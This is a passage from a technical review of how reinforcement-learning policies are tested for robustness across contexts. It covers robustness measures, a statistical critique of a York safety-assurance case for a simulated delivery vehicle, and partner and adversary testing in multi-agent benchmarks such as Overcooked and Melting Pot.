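New combinations of familiar values are a case in between. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, a policy trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Setting both to 0.5 tests such a combination, whereas setting friction to 0.2 tests extrapolation. Similarly, a van trained on wet days and dry nights meets a new combination on its first wet night.

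Policies can perform far worse outside the range of environments they were trained in. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to swing a simulated pendulum upright and balance it. They trained on pendulum lengths from 0.07 to 1.58, in the simulator's units, and tested on lengths from 0.01 to 10. On their scale, 0 matches random actions and 1 matches a policy trained only at the default length. Their method scored 1.01 on the four test lengths inside the training range and −0.03 on the six outside it.

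The score over all ten lengths was 0.38, which does not represent performance either inside or outside the range. It also depends on which lengths the researchers chose. With eight lengths inside the range and two outside, the same policy would have scored about 0.80.

Extrapolation does not always lower the score. A policy for a four-legged robot, trained on body masses from 25 to 75 and tested on masses from 1 to 100, scored 1.04 inside the training range and 1.06 outside it. But each score is relative to a policy trained at the default mass and tested in the same context, so the score would also hold steady if both policies got worse together.

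Researchers often summarise the difference between training and testing as the generalisation gap,

gap = (average result on C_train) − (average result on C_test).

A small gap is reassuring only if the results are good. A policy that acts at random has a gap of zero because it does equally badly in both sets. The gap also shrinks if the test contexts are easier. In Fei and colleagues' tests with image noise, the model π₀ dropped more than the related model π₀-fast but still scored higher. π₀ fell by 14.8 percentage points, from 94.2% to 79.4%, while π₀-fast fell by 9.7 points, from 85.5% to 75.8%.

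Kirk and colleagues see some use for the gap as a supplement to test results, for example when choosing between policies that test similarly. They note that someone moving to a new setting might prefer the policy with the smaller gap because its results may be more predictable. For a safety requirement, though, the test result must take priority over the gap.

### How policies fare outside their training contexts

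A policy can fail in new contexts even when they come from the same distribution as the training contexts. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), Kenton, Filos and colleagues trained policies on 5 × 5 grids, each with one goal and one square of lava. The grids shared the same rules and differed only in layout. They counted a timeout as an acceptable failure and a step onto the lava as a catastrophe. Policies that performed perfectly on their training grids still walked into the lava on some new ones, even after training on 1,000 grids.

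Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks reduced these catastrophes, as did adding a network that blocked moves it classed as dangerous. But with more than 100 training grids, policies that used the blocking network solved fewer grids than ordinary policies, possibly because it blocked too many safe moves.

In CoinRun, a jumping game in which the policies trained on between 10 and 200 levels, perfect training results were not enough to prevent catastrophes, and averaging over five networks made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect that timing explains this. On the grid, the fatal move comes one step before the lava, but in CoinRun a policy cannot turn back once it jumps, and it lands several steps later. Disagreement among the five networks helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead, but it helped less over ten steps.

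These were toy worlds, but newer policies have the same kind of difficulty. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which argues for making the context explicit in training, describes trained agents as typically unable to move to settings even slightly different from their own. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), researchers trained driving policies in one town of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and tested them in four others. The mean success rates of three methods in the new towns were 14.3%, 6.8% and 5.8%. The method with the lowest success rate also had the slowest collisions, averaging 4.9 km/h against about 11 km/h for the other two. Which method did best therefore depends on whether the requirement is to reach the destination or to avoid harm.

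Moving to a different town changes many things at once. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) separated five of them: the scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day, and the kind of road users nearby. They tested policies in a simulator built from recordings of real drives, changing between zero and three factors at a time. On average, success fell by 31% when the scene changed from rural to urban, and by the same amount when day changed to night. It fell by 10% when animals replaced cars and by 7% in rain.

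Which changes were made mattered more than how many. For one network that had trained on rural summer days, success fell from 100% to 63% with one change, then only to 56% with two and 49% with three. A policy that used image features from BLIP-2, a large pre-trained model, stayed between 88% and 90% throughout, but it needed more than two seconds for each decision, far too slow for a vehicle in traffic. Each run lasted at most 200 steps at 30 steps per second, so "success" meant driving for less than seven seconds without the run ending early.

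The effects of combined changes did not simply add up. The BLIP-2 policy completed every run in its training conditions, 92.1% on rural roads at night and 60.6% in town by day. If the two losses added up, it would complete about 53% in town at night, but it completed 84.8%. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may restore some of the visible edges that darkness removes. In other cases, changing both the season and the time of day from day to night reduced performance far more than night alone did on average. Errors added up almost perfectly in the pedestrian detector that Gauerhof and colleagues tested, but that pattern does not hold in general.

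Robot arms show a broadly similar pattern, with large losses under some changes and small ones under others. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model with 96.8% success on the standard LIBERO tasks and 80.0% under LIBERO-Plus's changes. Its success was 94.9% with altered lighting but 60.8% when the arm started in a different position. Across six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), average success was 58.3% with changed cameras and 60.4% with changes to the robot. Both studies used the changes that Fei and colleagues designed, so they are not independent evidence that cameras and starting positions are the hardest dimensions. It is also unclear how to compare turning a camera 20 degrees with dimming a lamp. *RoboSeed* cautions that the categories differ in difficulty.

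These tests do show that the standard score is a poor guide to choosing a model. In *LIBERO-MOR*, the model AVA-VLA succeeded in 95% of normal runs and CogACT in 94%. Under disturbances, AVA-VLA succeeded in 50% and CogACT in 58%.

### Four measures of robustness

Once testers have found F(c), the probability that a run in context c breaks the requirement, they still have to decide whether the component passes. The answer can depend on how they combine the values of F(c) across contexts.

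Take a van that makes 90% of its trips on dry days, 8% on wet days and 2% at night. It fails on 0.1% of dry trips, 1% of wet ones and 20% of night ones. Its average failure rate is

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.08 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.09% + 0.08% + 0.40% = 0.57%.

The van passes if the requirement is an average failure rate below 1%. It fails if the requirement is a failure rate below 5% in every condition. Two further measures lie between these extremes:

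| Measure | Definition | Result for the van |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Σ p(c) F(c) | 0.57% |
| Worst case | The largest F(c) for any c in C | 20% |
| Quantile at level α | The smallest f for which contexts with F(c) ≤ f have a total probability of at least α | 1% at α = 0.95 |
| Share meeting a limit τ | The total probability of contexts with F(c) ≤ τ | 98% at τ = 5% |

The quantile here is a high quantile of failure, which is the same thing as a low quantile of success.

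The average does not show that night trips make up 2% of the total but 70% of the failures. In 100,000 trips, the van would fail 570 times, 400 of them at night. The average also depends on the proportion of trips in each condition. If night trips replaced dry ones until they made up 5% of the total, the average would rise to 1.17% and exceed the 1% limit, even though the van's policy had not changed. Benchmarks commonly give every test condition equal weight. That method would give this van an average of 7%, which does not describe a fleet that drives mostly on dry days.

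Testers can calculate the worst case from a range of contexts without knowing their proportions. The result doesn't show how common the bad condition is, or how the policy performs in the rest of the range. A policy with a 20% failure rate everywhere has the same worst case as this van. The result also depends on how finely testers divide the conditions. Suppose that three quarters of the night trips use lit streets, where the van fails 5% of the time, and a quarter use unlit ones, where it fails 65% of the time. The night average is still 20%, but the worst case is 65%. If testers widen the range far enough, for example to include a blizzard, any van will fail.

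Robust reinforcement learning trains policies for the worst dynamics in some set, and a common simplification makes the worst case even harsher by choosing the dynamics separately for each pair of state and action. The road can then become slippery exactly when the van brakes and dry again when it skids. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it assumes an environment that works against the agent. Looking for the worst context is milder, since the context must stay the same for the whole run, but it still assumes that the agent will face the worst one.

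A quantile does not depend on how extreme the values beyond its cut-off are. At the 95% level the van's result is 1%, and it would still be 1% if the van crashed on every night trip. At the 99% level the result is 20%. A developer who can choose the level after seeing the results can therefore choose which figure to report.

One remedy is to average over the worst part of the distribution. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines this measure, the conditional value at risk, for the total reward of individual runs, but it works for contexts too. The worst 5% of the van's trips consist of all the night trips (2%) and some of the wet ones (3%), so the tail average is

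(0.02 × 20% + 0.03 × 1%) / 0.05 = 8.6%.

The same number is also the highest average that could result if the probability of any condition were up to 20 times what the developers assumed. A tail average therefore gives some protection against a mistaken p(c) without assuming that every trip takes place at night.

The share of contexts that meet a limit is easy to explain to a regulator, but it doesn't show how far the other contexts are from meeting it. The van meets a 5% limit in conditions that make up 98% of its trips, and that share would be the same whether its failure rate at night were 6% or 100%. The choice of limit can also change which model ranks higher, as it does in Cui and colleagues' hardware tests. Cosmos Policy had a success rate, averaged over the levels of severity, of at least 75% on 9 of the 11 kinds of hardware change, and OFT-Plus did on 7. With a limit of 60%, OFT-Plus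 passed all 11 and Cosmos Policy passed 10.

The other measures also rank these two models in different orders. Cosmos Policy had the higher average, 80.8% against 79.6% for OFT-Plus. But its worst result was 41.9%, when the controller ran at a different rate than in training, while OFT-Plus never fell below 60.8%. Cosmos Policy might be a reasonable choice for an engineer who is confident that the controller will run at its training rate, but otherwise OFT-Plus is the better choice.

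*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) explains such disagreements in a study of water supply and flood protection. Every robustness measure involves three choices: what to count as performance (the raw result, the shortfall from the best alternative, or whether it meets a limit), which scenarios to include, and how to combine them. Two measures will rank a pair of options alike if one option does better in every scenario. They tend to disagree when they differ in these choices and each option does worse than the other in some scenarios, as with Cosmos Policy and OFT-Plus.

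McPhail and colleagues advise matching the measure to the consequences of failure. Running out of water severely harms a city, so its planners should look at the extreme scenarios, whereas a project to restore a stream can consider a wider and milder range. A van's developers can apply the same reasoning to separate requirements. An average over p(c) is adequate for late parcels, because a punctual delivery on one day partly makes up for a late one on another. For collisions with pedestrians, the developers need a limit in each condition, because safe trips in daylight don't make up for hitting someone at night.

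## A worked case: assuring a simulated delivery vehicle

AMLAS-RL adapts the York method to policies that learn by trial and error. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, which Calum Imrie and four colleagues at York published in July 2025, applies it to a small simulated delivery vehicle. The paper reports enough figures for readers to check its conclusions, which matters because the vehicle's success rate was within one percentage point of the required rate.

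### Plans in place of datasets

A policy that learns by driving generates its own data, so Imrie and colleagues replace AMLAS's three datasets with three plans. The training plan covers which simulator to use, how runs begin and end, and what the developers record. The internal test plan describes how the developers will evaluate the trained policy. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers, as with AMLAS's verification data.

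AMLAS also sets criteria of accuracy, completeness, relevance and balance for data, and developers can apply the same criteria to a simulator. Its physics should match the real vehicle's, and its scenes should cover the operating environment. The inputs it gives the policy should resemble those from the deployed sensors. Training should make the policy explore widely and return to situations where it needs more practice.

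The requirements change too, because engineers can rarely say whether a single wheel command is safe and so set requirements for whole runs. If the policy controls the entire vehicle, its requirements are the same as the vehicle's, but they overlap less if it controls only the steering.

Imrie and colleagues advise against judging a policy by its reward, since it may earn a high reward through behavior nobody wanted. Their example is a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. The verification team should therefore measure collisions and other harms directly.

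### The vehicle and its requirements

The vehicle has two wheels, and the policy sets the speed of each between −1 and 1. The vehicle has to reach a goal in an area that contains one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, which represent hazards to the goods, such as radiation. Three rings of 16 range sensors surround the vehicle, one ring for the goal, one for the zones and one for the obstacle. The policy receives 48 numbers at each step and returns two. The battery starts at 250 units and loses one per step whatever the vehicle does, so the vehicle has 250 steps to reach the goal.

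In each run, the simulator places the vehicle, the goal, the zones and the obstacle at random. The set-up matches a standard task in Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated environments for research on safe reinforcement learning. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page describes the standard version, in which the simulator picks positions uniformly from a square three units wide and directions at random.

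The vehicle has three safety requirements:

1. It must reach the goal with energy left with a probability of at least 0.6.
2. It must not spend more than 20 steps in unsafe zones.
3. It must collide with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

The second requirement comes from a hazard analysis, which found a substantial risk to the goods after about 20 steps in total. The requirement's wording could also mean a single stay of 20 steps, but the tests measure the total for each run.

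The developers planned an initial 500 training runs. They let each run last up to 500 steps, twice what the battery allows, so that the policy could explore. The policy earned reward for getting closer to the goal and lost 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The printed formula subtracts a negative cost, which would reward collisions, but the trained vehicle collided rarely enough to suggest a misprint.

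| | Internal test | General verification | Starts near the obstacle | Model check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | Built from 5,000 |
| Reached the goal with energy left | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

(The figure of 7.56% cannot be exact, since it would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 runs.)

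Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle generally meets its requirements but fails the first two when it starts 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The vehicle did not pass verification, and they advise returning to the data management stage to reconsider all three plans.

Internal test runs ended at the goal, in a collision or with an empty battery. If 60.2% reached the goal and about 7.6% collided, about 32% ran out of energy, a failure that the paper does not discuss. Successful runs ended with an average of 161 units left, so they took about 89 steps. The vehicles that ran out of energy had therefore driven for nearly three times as long as a typical successful one. They had probably got stuck or were wandering, in which case a bigger battery would not help much.

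### Whether 60.2% is enough

The developers compared the average result with the requirement, and 60.2% is more than 60%. But the observed rate in 1,000 runs can easily differ from the true rate by a percentage point or two. If p̂ is the observed rate and n the number of runs, an approximate lower bound with 95% confidence is

p̂ − 1.645 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) = 0.602 − 1.645 × 0.0155 ≈ 0.577.

The test therefore supports a true success rate of at least 57.7%, which is below the requirement. The 500 general verification runs support a rate of at least 57.2%. A vehicle with a true rate of 59% would get at least 600 successes in 1,000 runs about 27% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would do so about half the time. The developers would have needed about 626 successes to show that the vehicle met the requirement.

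A longer test is not a practical remedy. If the observed rate stayed at 60.2%, the lower bound would reach 60% only when

n = 1.645² × 0.602 × 0.398 / 0.002² ≈ 160,000 runs.

Even then, a vehicle whose true rate was 60.2% would have only an even chance of passing, because its observed rate might be slightly lower. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 370,000 runs. A policy with a true rate of 65% would have an 80% chance of passing with about 580 runs, so the developers would do better to improve the policy than to extend the test.

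The same arithmetic weakens the finding of failure near the obstacle. The vehicle succeeded there in 144 of 250 runs, and one with a true rate of exactly 60% would do no better about 24% of the time. The data are compatible with any true rate from about 51 to 64%. The success rate also does not clearly differ from that of the general runs, since the gap of 3.2 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of 3.8. The data therefore do not adequately support Imrie and colleagues in treating 60.2% as a pass and 57.6% as a failure.

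It is also unclear whether the first requirement's probability of 0.6 applies to the whole mixture of starting positions or to each kind separately. In the standard square, the ring between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle takes up less than 2% of the area, so 500 random runs would include about nine such starts, or fewer if the simulator keeps objects further apart. A poor result there would hardly change the average, so a verification team has good reason to test these starts separately, as this one did.

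The results are better for the collision requirement. The internal and general tests give upper bounds on the collision rate of about 9% and 7%, both below the 10% limit. For starts near the obstacle, 19 collisions in 250 runs give an upper bound of about 11%, so the requirement remains unproven for those starts.

### Why an average cannot establish a limit

The second requirement limits time in unsafe zones to 20 steps. The general runs averaged about 16, but that average is weak evidence of how many runs stayed within the limit. If three quarters of the runs spent 21 steps in the zones and the rest spent none, the average would be 15.75, even though most runs would break the requirement. The average could also be 16 if every run stayed below 20.

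The firmest negative result in the case is that the vehicle broke the second requirement when it started near the obstacle. Those runs averaged 23.48 steps, so some must have exceeded the limit of 20. Since no run can last more than 250 steps, at least 4 of the 250 runs did, and the true number is probably much larger.

For the general runs, the team needed to count how many spent more than 20 steps in unsafe zones. The developers planned to record this time for every training run, and doing the same in testing would have provided the count with no extra work. The requirement also needs an allowed probability, because no number of successful runs can prove that the vehicle will never exceed the limit.

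### What the Markov chain adds

The verification team's remaining evidence came from model checking, in which a program calculates whether a mathematical model of a system has a stated property. Their model was a discrete-time Markov chain, which *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) defines as a set of states, a probability of starting in each, and a probability of moving from each state to every other state in one step.

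The simulator's full state is too detailed for model checking, so the team reduced it to four quantities: the vehicle's status (travelling, in an unsafe zone, collided or arrived), its remaining energy, its distance from the obstacle and its distance from the unsafe zones. They estimated the transition probabilities from 5,000 runs. The model checker PRISM then calculated a 60.4% probability that the vehicle would reach the goal.

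This is probably just the average of another 5,000 runs, not independent confirmation of the test results. Suppose 40 of 100 runs come close to the obstacle and 10 of those 40 hit it. The chain gives a collision probability of 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, the same as counting 10 collisions in 100 runs.

The same thing happens in a chain of any size if the transition probabilities are plain frequencies, the starting probabilities come from the same runs, and every run continues to its end. Let v(s) be the average number of visits to state s per run, μ(s) the share of runs that start there, and P(s′, s) the share of departures from s′ that lead to s. Then

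v(s) = μ(s) + Σ v(s′) P(s′, s),

where the sum covers all the states s′ from which a run can continue. The recorded runs satisfy this equation, and so does the chain. Since it has only one solution, the chain must reproduce the recorded averages exactly, including the success rate, the collision rate and the time in unsafe zones. It does so even if the four quantities describe the vehicle badly.

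The 60.4% therefore has the uncertainty of a 5,000-run sample, with a lower bound of about 59.3%. Pooling those runs with the 1,500 other randomly placed runs raises the bound to about 59.4%, which is still below the requirement.

A chain can also be used to estimate other probabilities, such as that of a collision once the vehicle is 0.3 metres from the obstacle with 50 units of energy left. These estimates depend heavily on the choice of states, and this chain leaves out the vehicle's speed, heading and distance from the goal. Suppose 50 vehicles approach the obstacle fast and 10 of them hit it, while another 50 approach slowly and none hit it. A chain that ignores speed gives both groups a 10% risk, which is the correct average but half the fast group's true risk of 20%. Imrie and colleagues recommend checking whether a simplified model still captures the important elements of the system,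 but they do not report doing so for this chain.

Sparse data are a further problem. If the team divided each distance into ten intervals, the chain would have at least 250 × 10 × 10 = 25,000 states. The 5,000 runs contain at most 1.25 million steps, or 50 per state on average, with far fewer for rare states. A transition that is possible but never occurred in the data gets a probability of zero. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) addresses this by calculating a confidence interval for each transition probability and deriving from these an interval for the final answer. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) and *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) also use intervals, whereas the York team reported single figures.

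Wang and colleagues compared learned chains with direct sampling of runs on benchmark systems, two real systems and randomly generated models. They found that learning a chain might be less effective than sampling for the same amount of time. But they saw advantages in a chain when nobody can write a model by hand, or when a property has no time limit and finite runs cannot show whether it holds. The second advantage does not apply to this vehicle, because its battery ends every run within 250 steps.

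### Errors in the printed formulas

The paper's formulas do not match the properties the team meant to check. In the definition of the vehicle's status, 2 means a collision and 3 means reaching the goal. The properties for PRISM then require status 2 with a probability of at least 0.6 and status 3 with a probability of at most 0.1. As written, a vehicle would satisfy them if it hit the obstacle on most missions and rarely reached the goal. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so Imrie and colleagues probably swapped the two numbers when they wrote up the work.

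The printed definitions also have two smaller problems. The first definition counts the goal as reached only when the vehicle's distance from it is exactly zero, which would almost never happen. The simulator's code, shown in Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example*, only requires the vehicle to come within the goal's radius. The formula for time in unsafe zones adds up the steps until the vehicle reaches status 2. According to PRISM's manual page *Reward-based properties*, such a sum is infinite if the chain may never reach the target. This vehicle often fails to reach status 2 under either reading of it, so the printed formula could not have produced the reported 17.52. Adding up the steps until the run ends for any reason would give a finite answer.

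These may all be slips in the write-up, but they would still matter in an assurance case, because a reviewer has to be able to trace each requirement to the exact property the team checked.

### What the tests varied

The random runs varied the layout and little else:

| Dimension of variation | In the tests |
|---|---|
| Positions of the vehicle, goal, zones and obstacle | Random in every run |
| Starting distance from the obstacle | 0.2 to 0.3 metres in 250 runs |
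| Wheel grip, weight and motor response | No variation described |
| Sensor noise and faults | None described |
| Number and movement of obstacles | One, which does not move by itself |
| Energy use | One unit per step |

The tests changed only the starting state of the contextual Markov decision process, and their layouts came from the range used in training. The results are evidence of robustness to new layouts from that range, but not to a slippery floor or a failed sensor. Some further tests would have been easy to add, because Safety-Gymnasium includes objects that move by themselves and lets users change the number, density and movement of objects, as its *Objects* page describes.

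The sensors also provide more information than real ones. Each ring detects only one kind of object, so every reading is already identified as coming from the goal or the obstacle. A real range sensor measures the distance to a surface without identifying it, so a real robot would need another component, possibly learned, to tell the objects apart. Errors in that component would add a dimension of variation that this case does not contain.

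Imrie and colleagues state that the vehicle and its environment "can be perfectly captured using Safety-Gymnasium". This claim is reasonable for an illustration in which the simulated world is the operating environment, but it means the case cannot test the part of AMLAS-RL in which developers justify their simulator.

### Later work at York

In *Safe But Not Sorry* (2026), Bethell, Gerasimou, Imrie and other York researchers train safer policies in the same simulator by making a policy more cautious where its estimates of danger are uncertain and the danger seems high. On the task closest to the delivery vehicle's, the average safety cost per run was 0.96, against 1.05 for the learning algorithm that the delivery vehicle used. That difference is small compared with the reported spreads of 0.33 and 0.39, though the improvement was larger on some harder tasks. The paper presents a training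 method rather than an assurance case, and it reports average costs, so a developer would still have to count how many runs exceed a limit.

Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the delivery task with a physical robot, such as the wheeled Husky, after training it in a simulator such as Gazebo. They do not appear to have published that case yet, but the group already has some experience with hardware. Imrie and Stefanakos (2025), in *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning*, describe applying AMLAS to an industrial robot arm that handles objects in a mock-up of a sealed box for radioactive material. They trained its policy in a Gazebo copy of the laboratory set-up, so they had to justify the simulator as well as the policy. Their proposed evidence includes the accuracy of the physics engine and the similarity between the simulated and physical set-ups.

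## Other agents as a dimension of variation

The York delivery vehicle shared its simulated area with only a single obstacle, which did not move. A real van shares the street with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, who respond to what it does. Their behaviour is a dimension of variation, like friction and fog, but it is harder to list, measure and simulate.

When several agents act at once, the next state depends on all their actions. Suppose the van takes action a while another driver takes action b. If the driver follows a fixed policy π, a tester can make the driver part of the environment by averaging over what the driver might do:

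T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | h) T(s′ | s, a, b),

where h is what the driver has observed so far. A driver who fails to brake 2% of the time then enters the van's transition probabilities in the same way as a patch of ice that causes a skid 2% of the time. Like black ice, the driver's policy is a part of the context that the van can only infer, in this case from how the driver behaves.

A fixed policy can still be responsive. A driver who always brakes when a van pulls out is reacting to the van, but follows the same rule in every run.

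Since one driver is one policy, the mixture of drivers in a town is a probability distribution over policies. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, define a population in this way, and draw each agent in a run independently from the distribution. The policies can differ in several respects:

| What varies | Example for the van |
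|---|---|
| Skill | A learner driver misjudges the gap at a junction |
| Attention | A driver looks at a phone and brakes late |
| Preferences | A courier in a hurry gives way to nobody |
| Conventions | Flashed headlights mean "go ahead" in one town and "keep back" in another |
| Number | Six cyclists pass instead of one |
| Response to the component | Pedestrians step out because they expect the van to stop |

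### Partner tests in a cooking game

The most detailed attempt to turn such a list into tests is *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021). The researchers wanted to know whether policies trained for the video game Overcooked could work with an unfamiliar human partner. In the game, two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup, which earns both of them 20 points. The researchers had tried pairing the policies with real people, but people differed so much that a clear result would have needed a huge sample.

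The researchers wrote tests instead, much as programmers write checks for unusual inputs. They found two things that could be unusual in a run, the state of the kitchen and the partner's policy. If the correct action would be the same with any partner, they classed the test as one of state robustness. For example, the policy should carry on as normal when there are stray objects on the counters. If the correct action depended on the partner, the test measured partner robustness. For example, the policy should step aside when a partner holding a soup insists on walking through. Some of these tests also required memory, because a partner who has left the keyboard looks just like one who has paused for a moment. The policy has to notice that the partner has been inactive for a while and take over their jobs.

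Knott and colleagues brainstormed situations of each kind and kept those in which the right action would be obvious to a person. To find situations they had missed, they then watched trained policies play and probed the policies' weak points by playing with them. The final suite had ten situations: five for state, three for partners and two for partners with memory. Each had several versions with objects and cooks in slightly different places, because such irrelevant details can change what a learned policy does. The score was the share of successes over 50 runs. They had developed the method on existing kitchens, so they designed four new ones for the experiment in case the method suited only the old ones.

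No policy trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-written planning program scored 86% on state, 95% on partners and 75% on memory, so the tests were not impossibly hard. The memory score is odd because the program's only use of the past was to move at random after getting stuck. Knott and colleagues take the program's scores as a sign that the tests capture reasonable behaviour, but the 75% also means that a policy can pass most of the memory tests without remembering much about its partner.

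The test scores and the usual measure, average reward with a set of 20 held-out partners, often gave different results. In one experiment, training runs started from situations that had occurred in games between humans. This raised the test scores, but average reward stayed level for policies trained with imitations of human players and fell for those trained with planning programs. In another, a policy trained with a mixture of both kinds of partner had a much higher average reward than one trained only with imitations, but about the same test scores. Its average reward was probably higher because the held-out partners were also a mixture of both kinds, so they resembled its training partners. A developer could easily mistake such an increase for robustness.

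The van's developers could write similar tests. A builder's trolley in the road would test state robustness, and a driver who refuses to reverse in a narrow street would test partner robustness. A car that has stopped with its engine running would test memory, because it becomes clear only over time whether the car is about to move. Knott and colleagues say that even a perfect score on such tests would not prove a policy robust.

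### Partners who make success impossible

A tester could let a program search for the partner with whom the policy does worst, instead of writing tests by hand. In a cooperative task, this fails if the program may choose any behaviour. Knott and colleagues point out that the worst partner in Overcooked stands at the delivery point. No soup gets through, so every policy scores zero and the tester learns nothing about any of them. Restricting the partner's behaviour avoids this, but the restricted partner may not resemble a real person.

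One remedy is to measure regret, which is the best score any policy could achieve with a given partner minus the score of the policy under test. Suppose the best possible score is 200 with a distracted partner and 0 with one who blocks the delivery point, and the tested policy scores 60 with the first and 0 with the second. Its regret is 140 with the distracted partner and 0 with the blocker. A search for the lowest score would select the blocker, while a search for the highest regret would select the distracted partner, with whom the policy could have done better. The drawback is the extra work of finding or estimating the best possible score for every partner.

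Adversarial traffic raises the same problem, since no policy can prevent a crash when other vehicles box in its van and ram it. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) tests driving policies with at most two hostile vehicles at a time, which makes the traffic less extreme but does not guarantee that an escape exists. In *WorldOcc* (2026), another driving benchmark, adversarial traffic lowered the scores of nearly every policy. That result would be more informative about the policies if it included an estimate of how many of the situations a perfect driver could have survived.

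### Unfamiliar populations

Handwritten tests take a lot of work, which Leibo and colleagues reduced by training the partner agents too. Their benchmark, Melting Pot, separates the physical world of a game, called the substrate, from the agents in it. Developers may train in the substrate as much as they like. The evaluators then test the developers' policies, called the focal population, alongside a background population that those policies have never encountered. The main score is the average reward of the focal agents alone.

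The proportions of focal and background agents matter. In what Leibo and colleagues call visitor mode, background agents are the majority, and a focal agent has to fit in with their conventions. In resident mode, focal agents are the majority, and the test is whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents are present. Another test fills every place with copies of one policy to find out what would happen if everyone behaved that way. For example, a van that always waits for others to go first might do well as a visitor, but four such vans meeting at a crossroads could block it.

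Leibo and colleagues found that policies trained to maximise the group's total reward were often less robust to unfamiliar agents than policies trained to maximise their own. The later edition, *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), has more than 50 substrates and 250 test scenarios, and allows players to have different roles, as a driver and a pedestrian do. Both teams suggest measuring the background agents' rewards as a secondary result. For the van, this would reveal whether its policy avoids collisions by forcing everyone else to brake.

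### Preparing for the worst mixture

Melting Pot does not specify which partners a policy should train with. Developers commonly give each available partner equal weight, which is a guess about the real mixture of partners. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) instead assume that nothing is known about the real mixture and train for the worst one. Training alternates between improving the policy's score with the current mixture and shifting the mixture towards the partners with whom the policy scores worst. In a second version, the mixture shifts towards the partners with whom the policy's regret is highest.

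If U(π, b) is the policy's expected score with partner b, and β(b) is the share of that partner in the mixture, the aim is

max over π of min over β of Σ β(b) U(π, b).

A policy's expected score with any mixture of a given set of partners is a weighted average of its scores with each partner, so it cannot be lower than its score with the worst one. The worst mixture therefore consists entirely of that partner.

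Villin and colleagues tested this on two of Melting Pot's kitchens, with three training runs per method. They used new partners of their own, trained in the same way as the training partners, and Melting Pot's standard ones:

| Training partners | New partners: average | New partners: worst | Melting Pot: average | Melting Pot: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst mixture by score | 196 | 66 | 274 | 225 |
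| Worst mixture by regret | 172 | 65 | 207 | 149 |
| Equal weights | 151 | 34 | 172 | 106 |
| Copies of itself | 117 | 7 | 101 | 29 |

Both versions of the method beat equal weighting on every measure, but it is unclear whether preparing for the worst is the reason. The policy trained with equal weights should have had the highest equally weighted average on the training partners, because it was trained to maximize that average. It scored 210, against 267 for the policy trained on the worst mixture by score, so the equal-weights training evidently stopped far short of the best policy. Villin and colleagues suggest that the shifting mixture acted as a curriculum and sped up learning. A longer training run might therefore narrow the gap.

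The floor also applies only to the partners in the set. The best policy's worst score was 225 with its training partners and 66 with the new ones. Villin and colleagues prove a guarantee for partners who are close to those in training. If the new partners' action probabilities differ from those of some training partner by less than ε in total, the worst score can fall by at most εT²r/2, where T is the number of steps and r is the largest reward in one step. Because T is squared, the guarantee weakens quickly as runs get longer. One of their experiments used a three-round game in which players choose whether to cooperate, with ε = 0.5 and rewards of up to 5. The worst score in training was 3, and the bound allows it to fall by 0.5 × 9 × 5 / 2 = 11.25 points. This guarantees only that the score will exceed −8.25, which is uninformative because scores in this game cannot be negative. In the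 test, the worst score stayed at 3.

In the same game, a policy optimized only for its lowest score trained almost entirely against a partner who never cooperated, so it never learned how to respond to one who did. Its highest regret was 9.0, worse than the 5.5 of a policy that acted at random. A van trained this way might treat every driver as hostile and so never leave the depot road.

### Opponents trained to win

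Testing a policy against its worst-case opponent is informative in competitive games, because beating the policy is a legitimate aim. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Gleave, 2022) describes experiments in which researchers froze a strong policy and trained an opponent solely to defeat it. These opponents reliably beat leading policies in simulated robotics games, and also beat superhuman Go programs. The defeated policies had learned by playing against themselves, which their developers expected to make them robust to other opponents. Training with a varied population of opponents did not prevent the attack but made it harder to find.

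Serious weaknesses had therefore gone unnoticed through a long record of wins against ordinary opponents. How much this matters for the van depends on whether anyone would look for such weaknesses. Gleave's opponents practised against a frozen copy of their target, and ordinary drivers have neither the means nor the motive to do that. The attacks prove that these weaknesses exist but don't measure how often a policy would encounter them by chance.

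### Replayed, rule-based and learned traffic

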